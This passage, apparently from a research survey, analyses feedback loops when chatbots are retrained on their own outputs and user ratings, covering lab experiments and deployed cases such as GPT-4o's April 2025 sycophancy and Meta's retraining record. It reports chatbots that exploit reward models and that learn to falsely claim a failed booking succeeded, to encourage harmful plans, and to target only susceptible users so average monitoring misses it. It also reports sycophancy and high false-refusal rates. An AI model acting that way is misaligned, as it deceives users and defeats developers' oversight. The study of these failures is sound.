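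In a second task, the share of creative-writing prompts fell from 20% to zero over five rounds, and the model's preference for non-creative answers grew. In a third task, hard mathematics problems fell from 40% to 20% of the prompts, also over five rounds. The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, which Wang and colleagues count as a reduction in bias, but overall accuracy also fell.

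The training method also affected how the bias changed. In a preliminary test with Direct Preference Optimization, the researchers built each comparison from scores for how coherent the text was. The right-leaning share stayed near 63% for two rounds and ended at 61–62%, while coherence improved. Imitation training on the same schedule of prompts increased the bias. The preference training result could easily differ if the comparisons came from readers with political preferences.

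To counter the bias, Wang and colleagues have the model write at least four candidate continuations per prompt, with extra ones for the shrinking group. They score each candidate for coherence and for similarity to the article's real continuation, then train on the best, taking more from the shrinking group. This worked better than any alternative they tried on the news task. On the creative-writing task, it came second to keeping all earlier data, including the original human text. A chatbot developer would struggle to copy the method because a new request has no real continuation to compare against. For most conversations, the developer would first have to find another stable signal to replace the similarity score.

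### How closely a model reproduces its training data

If a language model reproduced the frequencies in its training text exactly, training on its own output would change nothing. The drift over repeated rounds of such training depends on how far each model departs from its data, and Taori and Hashimoto (2023) use this departure to bound the drift in *Data Feedback Loops*.

In their setting, each round adds m human-written examples and k model-written ones to a growing pool, and the developer retrains on the whole pool. The prompts always come from the same distribution. They track an average, such as the share of toxic replies. A training method is uniformly faithful with error δ if the average in the model's output is always within δ of the average in its training data, whatever those data are. If this error does not grow as the pool does, the model's average never differs from the original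 human average by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

To derive this limit, suppose the average in the pool has drifted by d. The next model can be off by at most d + δ. Since a fraction k/(m+k) of the new data comes from that model, the new data are off by at most k(d+δ)/(m+k). The pool can keep drifting only while this is larger than d, so d cannot exceed kδ/m. Adding the model's own error δ gives the limit. With four model-written examples for every human one, an initial error can grow at most fivefold.

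The method used to select words from the model's probabilities has a large effect on δ. If two-thirds of the training examples for a prompt give one answer, a model that samples from its probabilities gives that answer two-thirds of the time, while a model that always picks the most probable answer gives it every time. Taori and Hashimoto tested this by having GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete sentences. They started with 20,000 human-written examples and added 1,000 human-written and 4,000 model-written ones per round for about twelve rounds. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable words that together make up 90% of the probability. The other used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial texts as it writes and returns the most probable one at the end.

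Toxicity didn't grow under either method. Toxic text made up 14.5% of the first models' output and 23% of the human data. By the end, the share was still 14.5% with sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search, further from the human level. The methods differed more in repetition. The researchers counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output and averaged 0.1 per text in the human data. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

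The beam-search result exceeds the bound. For a pool of this size, the round-by-round version of the theorem allows a drift of 1.92δ after twelve rounds. The estimate of δ from the first model is 2.4, so the count should have stayed below about 4.7. Taori and Hashimoto explain that beam search does not meet the theorem's conditions. The first model's error measures only how faithful the model is to the original human data, and a method can depart further from its training data once those data contain many repetitive texts. The count stayed within its limit under sampling.

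Training the model for five times as many steps, until it had nearly memorised its data, stabilised beam search. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent, and the share of it that the model had memorised rose from 11% to 25%.

Their image experiments ran for longer. In one, each classifier labelled pictures to train the next, and when models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. In another, models labelled the gender of people in pictures of various activities. For activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the human labels were female, compared with 90% of the first model's labels, and the models' share reached 97% within 16 rounds. For activities that mostly showed men, the labels became more male. Both sets of labels moved towards an extreme, as in the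 bounded runaways described earlier.

Chatbots that sample their replies should have a fairly small δ when they are trained only to imitate. But the bound leaves out selection. If users prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time and training makes the chatbot agreeable every time, training overshoots that preference by 40 points by design. Even with equal amounts of human and model-written data, the bound would then allow a drift of 80 points and guarantee very little.

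### Four rounds of refitting the reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the full reward-model loop for four rounds. In each round, a chatbot with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions. A fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of human raters. The researchers fitted a much smaller reward model to those choices and trained the chatbot against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds, which gives a better estimate of chance variation than most such experiments provide.

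In the first round, training raised the chatbot's gold score at first, but the score fell below zero once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point. The small reward model still rated it highly. Refitting the reward model on new replies largely fixed this. The gap between the two scores narrowed when the chatbot restarted from the same initial model each round and the reward model learned from the choices of every round so far. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Using only the latest round's choices also helped, but less.

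Starting each round from the last trained chatbot worked much worse. After the chatbot overoptimised again in the second round, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since training has little to reinforce once a chatbot has almost stopped producing good replies. Starting from a blend of the last chatbot and the checkpoint it was trained from led to steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. This supports the earlier argument that the starting checkpoint can determine where a loop ends up.

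The gold score could have levelled off after three rounds without the chatbot converging to a stable model. The chatbot always restarts from the same place and trains for the same number of steps, which limits how far it can move from that starting point. Its replies could also keep changing while the gold score stays constant, because different replies can score equally well.

Wolf and colleagues also relate their loop to the theorem by Perdomo and colleagues. They treat the reward model as the deployed model, and the replies of a chatbot trained against it as the data it produces. A reward model is then stable if refitting it after the chatbot has optimised against it leaves it unchanged. They argue that the theorem generally gives no guarantee here, because a small change in the reward model can change the best chatbot a great deal. In their own experiments, for example, the penalty for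 moving away from the starting model had a strength of τ = 0.0001, so if training ran to the optimum, a lead of only 0.001 in reward would multiply a reply's odds by about 22,000. Stopping after 6,000 steps probably limited the chatbot more than the penalty did.

The gold model's preferences never changed, so the experiment tests how errors in the reward model develop over several rounds, but not what happens when people's tastes change in response to the chatbot.

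### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the latest version talked to users played by another language model, which also produced the ratings. The researchers labelled the best conversations thumbs up and the worst thumbs down, then trained the next version on these conversations with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs a rating of each conversation rather than comparisons between conversations. They repeated this until the average rating stopped rising.

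The starting model behaved well in almost all test scenarios, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one scenario, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and its booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to respond badly to being told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users who wanted to do something harmful rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

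This looks like the runaway under fixed tastes that Ferbach and colleagues proved for curated data. However, the researchers stopped the loop when ratings levelled off and examined the highest-rated version, so any later oscillation or decline would not appear in the main results.

They then made only some users susceptible. When 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and behaved normally with everyone else. If it misled all of these users and nobody else, only 2% of its replies would be harmful, so a developer who tracked average behaviour would see almost no change. Standard tests for toxicity and flattering agreement often showed no deterioration either.

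Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved scores on safety tests. One likely reason is that the examples covered different requests from those the simulated users made. In Hardt's mixtures, too, fixed data help only in the contexts they cover. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training set worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

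### One end state or several

Loops with the same rules can end in different places, as happened with the chatbot that began from its own failed version. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) find the same in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, using a simulation of competing chatbots. The simulation has 5,000 users and four chatbots, each represented by a single number for political position. Users tend to choose a chatbot close to their own views, and each chatbot moves slightly towards its own users' feedback at each of 100 steps.

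The simulated loop has several end states. A chatbot that starts slightly to the left usually ends further left, and the correlation between starting and final positions is 0.974. The initial differences grew, so slow forgetting cannot explain this correlation. If feedback did not depend on a chatbot's position, each step would keep 94% of the remaining difference, leaving only 0.2% after 100 steps. When all four chatbots learned from the pooled feedback of all users, the separation largely disappeared. Törnberg and colleagues also fine-tuned real language models to estimate how strongly feedback moves them, but did not retrain those models in a loop, so the evidence for several end states comes only from the simulation.

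### What a few rounds can show

The experiments with language models differ most in what a release is allowed to change.

| Experiment | Rounds | What the last model changes in the next training set | What stays fixed or follows a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 or 5 | The text of the replies | The mix of prompts |
| Taori and Hashimoto | About 12 | The text of the model-written share | The prompts and the human-written share |
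| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | Which replies the rater compares | The rater's preferences |
| Williams and colleagues | Until ratings level off | The conversations and their ratings | How users judge a given conversation |

None of these experiments allows users' standards to change in response to earlier releases, so they provide no evidence on whether people come to like a chatbot's style or tire of it. They do show that repeated retraining can amplify a bias even when those standards stay fixed.

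Short loops also cannot reliably distinguish slow convergence from slow drift. After five rounds, a loop with a release multiplier of 0.95 still has 77% of its initial distance from the stable value and will eventually settle there, while a loop with a multiplier of 1.05 has 128% and will keep moving away. Suppose that 50% of a chatbot's replies are initially agreeable and the stable value is 10 points away. After five rounds, the share has moved 2.3 points towards that value in the first loop and 2.8 points away from it in the second. If the researchers test 1,000 replies from each model, the sampling error of such a change is about 2.2 points, so they could not confidently tell either movement from noise.

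Nobody knows the stable value in advance, so a rising share could be approaching a higher stable value or leaving a lower one, and measuring the direction more precisely would not show which. The sign of convergence is that the steps get smaller. Here the first step is 0.5 points in both loops, and the fifth is 0.41 points in one and 0.61 in the other. To tell from these two steps alone whether the steps are shrinking or growing, the researchers would need roughly four million test replies per model.

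A multiplier of 2 or −2 would be obvious within five rounds, and so would rapid convergence. The short experiments are therefore evidence against strong instability in the imitation loops they tested, but a developer who releases a model every month for several years also needs to know about multipliers close to 1. Adding rounds helps only if the experiment stays realistic. Gauthier and colleagues ran 500 rounds, but each used only a single prompt.

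### A direct test of the theorems

A better experiment would start two copies of a chatbot with different behaviour and retrain each on conversations with its own users. The two groups of users would follow the same rules and never mix. The release multiplier would then apply to the gap between the copies, which researchers can measure without knowing the stable value. If one copy starts out agreeable 30% of the time and the other 70%, the 40-point gap shrinks to 31 points after five rounds if the multiplier is 0.95, or grows to 51 if it is 1.05. With 1,000 test replies per copy, the sampling error in the gap is about two points.

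Outside changes also affect a comparison of two copies less than they affect the estimate from three successive models. In Hardt's recursion, the stable signal cancels out of the gap between the copies, so news or new topics that reached both groups of users equally would move both copies without changing the gap.

Randomness in training would still make the result uncertain. Suppose that the shares from two training runs on the same log typically vary by 3 points around their average. Because errors carry over from one round to the next, the gap would be uncertain by about 9 to 11 points after five rounds. Using ten pairs of copies would reduce this to about 3 points. Running more rounds would also help, because after 14 rounds the gap would have roughly halved at a multiplier of 0.95 and nearly doubled at 1.05.

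This design measures the multiplier, but a test of the theory should also predict it. The researchers could first measure, over a single round, how much the ratings change with the chatbot, the reward model with the ratings, and the next chatbot with the reward model. Multiplying these three slopes gives the predicted multiplier for the whole loop. They could then vary the penalty so that the predicted multiplier is above 1 in some runs and below 1 in others. In the earlier two-reply example with users who come to like what they see (k = 1), the multiplier near an even mix is 1.25 at τ = 0.2 and 0.83 at τ = 0.3. Over five rounds, a small gap of 5 points should grow to about 15 at τ = 0.2 and shrink to about 2 at τ = 0.3. If both gaps shrank, something missing from the theory would be stabilising the loop.

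The simulated users' standards would need to respond to earlier versions of the model, with some populations coming to like common replies, some tiring of them and some unaffected. Another copy of the model should retrain every round on new conversations with a model that never changes. This copy's releases could not affect its data, so its changes would show how much of the drift comes from training itself and from outside events.

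Experiments should also vary the starting gap between copies, because copies that start far apart can settle in different end states. In the two-reply example with k = 1 and τ = 0.1, copies that start at 40% and 60% agreeable end at opposite extremes.

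## What deployed chatbots show

The simulated users in these experiments never changed their standards in response to earlier releases, but real users might. Deployed chatbots are therefore the obvious place to look for the feedback loops that the theory describes, but their record is hard to interpret because developers publish little about how they retrain and intervene when a release goes badly.

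### Who retrains on human feedback, and how often

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, before ChatGPT was released, updated a research chatbot and its reward model about once a week using new human judgements. At each turn of a conversation, a crowdworker saw two replies and chose the more helpful one or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Each new chatbot then wrote replies for the next batch of comparisons. The crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, but they were doing a set task. Users of a public product can leave or stop asking for things it does badly, so Anthropic's loop lacked some of the effects that a public release can have.

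OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT changes between major versions. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks. For each update, OpenAI takes a model that has only had its initial training on text, trains it on example replies by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

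Programming tools have the shortest intervals between releases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, a code editor, collects users' responses to its Composer model and can release a retrained version every five hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) claims that most other developers use fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months. Jain also works on Cursor, whose makers have an interest in presenting it as unusual. The claim fits how often OpenAI released models at the time, but Meta released new versions of its social chatbot about once a month.

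| System | Human signal used in training | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research chatbot, 2022 | Crowdworkers' choices between two replies | About a week | Bai and colleagues |
| Meta's AI characters, 2024–25 | Annotators' rankings, plus predicted user reactions for choosing examples | About a month | Nie and colleagues |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, 2024–25 | Several reward signals, with an extra one from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in April 2025 | About ten weeks | OpenAI |
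| Cursor's Composer, 2026 | Users' responses to the model's work | As little as five hours | Jackson and colleagues |

When releases come close together, a model may not learn from the one immediately before it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6.1 Sol reached the Work and Codex parts of ChatGPT on 29 September 2026, a week after GPT-6 Sol. Both probably learned mainly from conversations with older models. If every model in the linear recursion learned from the model two releases earlier, the releases would form two interleaved sequences. Each sequence would converge under the usual condition, but convergence would take twice as many releases.

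The data also come from several models. When GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October 2026, users on the Free and Go plans received a different version from those on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The notes mention a "model-improvement" setting, so the conversations available for training presumably depend on what users choose to share. A distribution map for ChatGPT would therefore have to describe how several models together affect a self-selected group of users.

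### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

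OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally trains its models.

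OpenAI's explanation is plausible because a small change in the weight of a reward can have a large effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 1 point higher than an agreeable one, and the thumbs reward scores the agreeable reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points, but at 40% the agreeable reply leads by 0.2 points. With an evenly balanced reference model and a penalty of τ = 0.1, the best chatbot gives the agreeable reply 2% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

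Users' tastes are identical in both cases, and no earlier release has influenced them. One round of training with a badly weighted reward can therefore produce a sycophantic chatbot without any feedback between releases. The episode supports the claim that user ratings can make a chatbot more likely to agree with users, but it doesn't show that this effect grows from one release to the next.

Meta found independent reasons to distrust thumbs ratings. Nie and colleagues report that users often skip the rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give a thumbs up once they have a concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and Nie and colleagues connect this tendency to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Both problems come from which replies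 users choose to rate, so they could occur even if every rating were sincere.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI tested the update before its release. The evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it.

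People may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, which would be negative feedback. OpenAI's first statement gives this explanation some support, because in it the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how interactions change over time. But the public complaints came within days, probably too soon for most people to have tired of the new style. The complaints could also have arisen without any change in tastes. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even if only 0.1% strongly disliked the update, that would be half a million people, and a small trial that averages everyone's ratings could easily miss them.

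OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The faulty version was therefore fully deployed for about four days. If OpenAI had drawn its next training set evenly from ten weeks of conversations, those days would have supplied about 6% of it. OpenAI does not say in either statement whether it trained on conversations from those days. In the theorems, a bad model shapes the entire next training set, but here the rollback removed most of that influence.

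The sycophancy may have started before the April release. In a post that 9to5Mac reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Two successive increases in sycophancy would look more like a runaway, but they would still be weak evidence of one, especially since each update changed several things. In its own account, OpenAI attributes the problem to the April release.

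### Changes of tone since GPT-5

Users later had the opposite complaint, that GPT-5 was too formal. In August 2025, OpenAI responded by announcing that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. In February 2026, an update gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports. ChatGPT thus seems to have become warmer with the April update, cooler with its reversal, warmer again in August and cooler again in February.

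This pattern is weaker evidence of oscillation than it looks. A rollback reverses the previous change by definition, so only the last two reversals count as evidence. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, both would still happen a quarter of the time. The list also leaves out GPT-5's launch. If GPT-5 was more formal than the GPT-4o version that OpenAI had restored, as the complaints suggest, then ChatGPT became less warm twice in a row and the changes did not alternate.

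The next updates are hard to place on a scale from cool to warm. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes its predecessor's tone as sometimes "cringe" and overbearing. The new model made fewer unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, which is arguably cooler, but it also refused fewer requests and moralised less, which is more accommodating. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant aimed for more natural conversation with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies, which concerns format as much as warmth.

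The public record is compatible with the oscillation that the theory predicts but doesn't establish it. Testing for it would require scoring every release on the same measure and checking whether each swing is a fixed multiple of the previous one, as it should be with a constant negative multiplier. OpenAI must have some such scores, because it claimed in August 2025 that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but its announcement gave no figures. The underlying models also changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, so differences in tone might have nothing to do with retraining on user data.

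### Users who tire or staff who overcorrect

Even a clear oscillation would not prove that users tire of what they get. Staff might read complaints about one version and correct the next one too far. In the linear recursion, these explanations can produce identical releases. Suppose first that users' reactions give b = −0.8, so that retraining follows

$$\theta' = 1 - 0.8\,\theta.$$

The stable value is 0.556. Now suppose instead that users' tastes never change and that 0.556 is what they want. Staff notice the direction of the error but correct it by 1.8 times its size:

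$$\theta' = \theta - 1.8\,(\theta - 0.556) = 1 - 0.8\,\theta.$$

Both loops produce the sequence 0, 1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.328. Hardt's method of estimating feedback from three successive models would return −0.8 for both, even though the released model has no effect on users' tastes in the second loop.

OpenAI's behaviour gives some support to the staff explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman conceded while the April update was rolling out that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. The company changed GPT-5's tone in the same month it released the model, much faster than its earlier ten-week cycle. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", but this could mean that OpenAI trained the model on ratings, that staff read complaints and changed the instructions, or both.

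Complaints could drive a similar cycle even if staff never overreact to any single one. Suppose half of users like a warm chatbot and half a formal one, and that people mostly complain when they are unhappy. Each release then draws complaints from the half that dislikes it, so a developer who follows the complaints will keep switching between warm and formal. *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* (Tom's Guide) reports that the change to GPT-5 drew an immediate backlash, which fits a divided population.

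A developer could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning users to the old version or a warmer one for a month, then asking both groups to rate the same warm replies. If exposure makes people tire of warmth, the group that used the warmer version should rate the replies lower. With 2,000 raters per group, the sampling error would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall in approval from 60% to 55%. The developer would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the chatbot, because those who stay probably enjoy it more.

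Dated records of staff decisions would also help if they included changes to reward weights, system prompts and instructions for raters. For example, a later entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. If replies became less agreeable after such a change, but users still rated any given reply as they had before, it would be much more likely that staff decisions caused the shift.

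### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta's record is longer and includes measurements. Nie and colleagues describe their process as "fundamentally stable and convergent" because unwanted behaviour usually faded within a few versions. False refusals, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request, exceeded 30% in internal tests around the fifth and sixth versions and fell to about 20% by the fifteenth. Emoji use rose sharply in the eleventh and twelfth versions and then dropped.

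However, the emoji problem did not correct itself. After the twelfth version, Meta's staff changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. The recovery is therefore evidence about retraining combined with human supervision, and retraining alone might have had a different result. The recovery was also partial, since the share of replies with emojis was still about 3.4 times as high in the last version as in the first, though staff may have wanted more emojis than the first version used.

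If the models were approaching a stable point, successive changes should have become smaller, but engagement shows no sign of this. The fourteenth version increased engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the product, by 8.8%, the largest gain of any version after launch. Users were evidently still responding to substantial differences between releases. New features make even this comparison difficult. Meta added image generation on request in the ninth version, which raised breadth by 1.7%, and unprompted images in the tenth.

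One of Meta's experiments shows a kind of feedback that can occur even if users don't change. The team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the chatbot's reward. Nevertheless, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the earlier turns in the training conversations, whose style the model copies. A previous version of the chatbot wrote many of those turns, so its style can carry over to the next version even if it has no effect on the ratings. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well as the reward model's input.

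### Human controls as part of the loop

The theorems assume that the developer deploys whatever retraining produces. In practice, staff can reject a candidate, restore an older model or change the instructions. These controls can stop a divergent loop, but they can also make an unstable one look settled. With b = −1.2, the recursion goes 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 and would keep swinging more widely. Suppose that staff reject any release that differs from the current one by more than 1.5. They accept the first three changes and then reject −0.488, so the model stays at 1.24. Retraining on its data produces the same rejected candidate every time. The deployed model has stopped changing, but it isn't performatively stable, because the stable value is 0.455.

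Controls work differently against a runaway. Each step may be small and popular, so it matters a great deal what each release is compared with. If a developer allows the share of agreeable replies to rise by at most 2 percentage points over the last release, the share can still go from 50% to 74% in twelve releases. A limit of 2 points above a fixed baseline of 50% would stop it at 52%. Moving and fixed reference models differ in the same way.

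After its twelfth version failed, Meta adopted a limit that moves with each release: a new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons with its predecessor, and ideally about 60%. Under Meta's formula for comparisons, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points. If the leads simply added up over eight releases, the eighth model would win 96% of comparisons with the model that preceded the first. The rule limits how much a single release can exploit errors in the reward model, but not how far the model can move over many releases.

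Meta also measured win rates separately on conversations from users and from internal testers, which could expose such exploitation. The twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal testers' conversations. Meta now treats a large gap between the two rates as a warning. This helps as long as the internal testers' conversations don't change in the same way as the users'.

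Tests drawn from user conversations may not provide a fixed standard. Meta periodically renews the prompts it uses for comparisons, so the test changes as its users do. OpenAI measured GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy partly on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and its error rate on these with web search was 22.5% lower than that of earlier models. If earlier models wrote the flagged replies, the test was selected for their mistakes, and a new model with different mistakes would look somewhat better even if it were no more accurate overall. A permanent set of questions avoids both problems, but OpenAI's fixed tests missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it.

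OpenAI has since strengthened its controls, promising to let behavioural problems block a release even when trials with users look good, to test for sycophancy before deployment, and to consider an early trial for volunteers. These changes probably make a repeat less likely. They also make the loop after April 2025 different from the one before, so one can't estimate a single multiplier from releases in both periods.

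### No published feedback coefficient in these accounts

Nie and colleagues publish no estimate of the sensitivity ε or the feedback coefficient b, and OpenAI gives none in its two statements on GPT-4o. Developers may have estimated them privately, since any company that runs two versions of a model side by side already has much of the necessary data.

Meta came close to estimating the feedback when it compared training on recent prompts with training on older ones, but it reported the difference in users' engagement. An estimate would require two other measurements: how much the two trained models differed in behaviour, and how much the model versions that produced the prompts did.

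A developer could estimate the release multiplier by running one round of the two-copy experiment proposed earlier, with real users assigned at random. Suppose one copy gives warm replies 40% of the time and the other 60%, and the models trained on their data give warm replies 52% and 44% of the time, respectively. The 20-point gap has become an 8-point gap in the opposite direction, so the release multiplier is −0.4. Staff decisions cannot have caused this change if they were the same for both copies.
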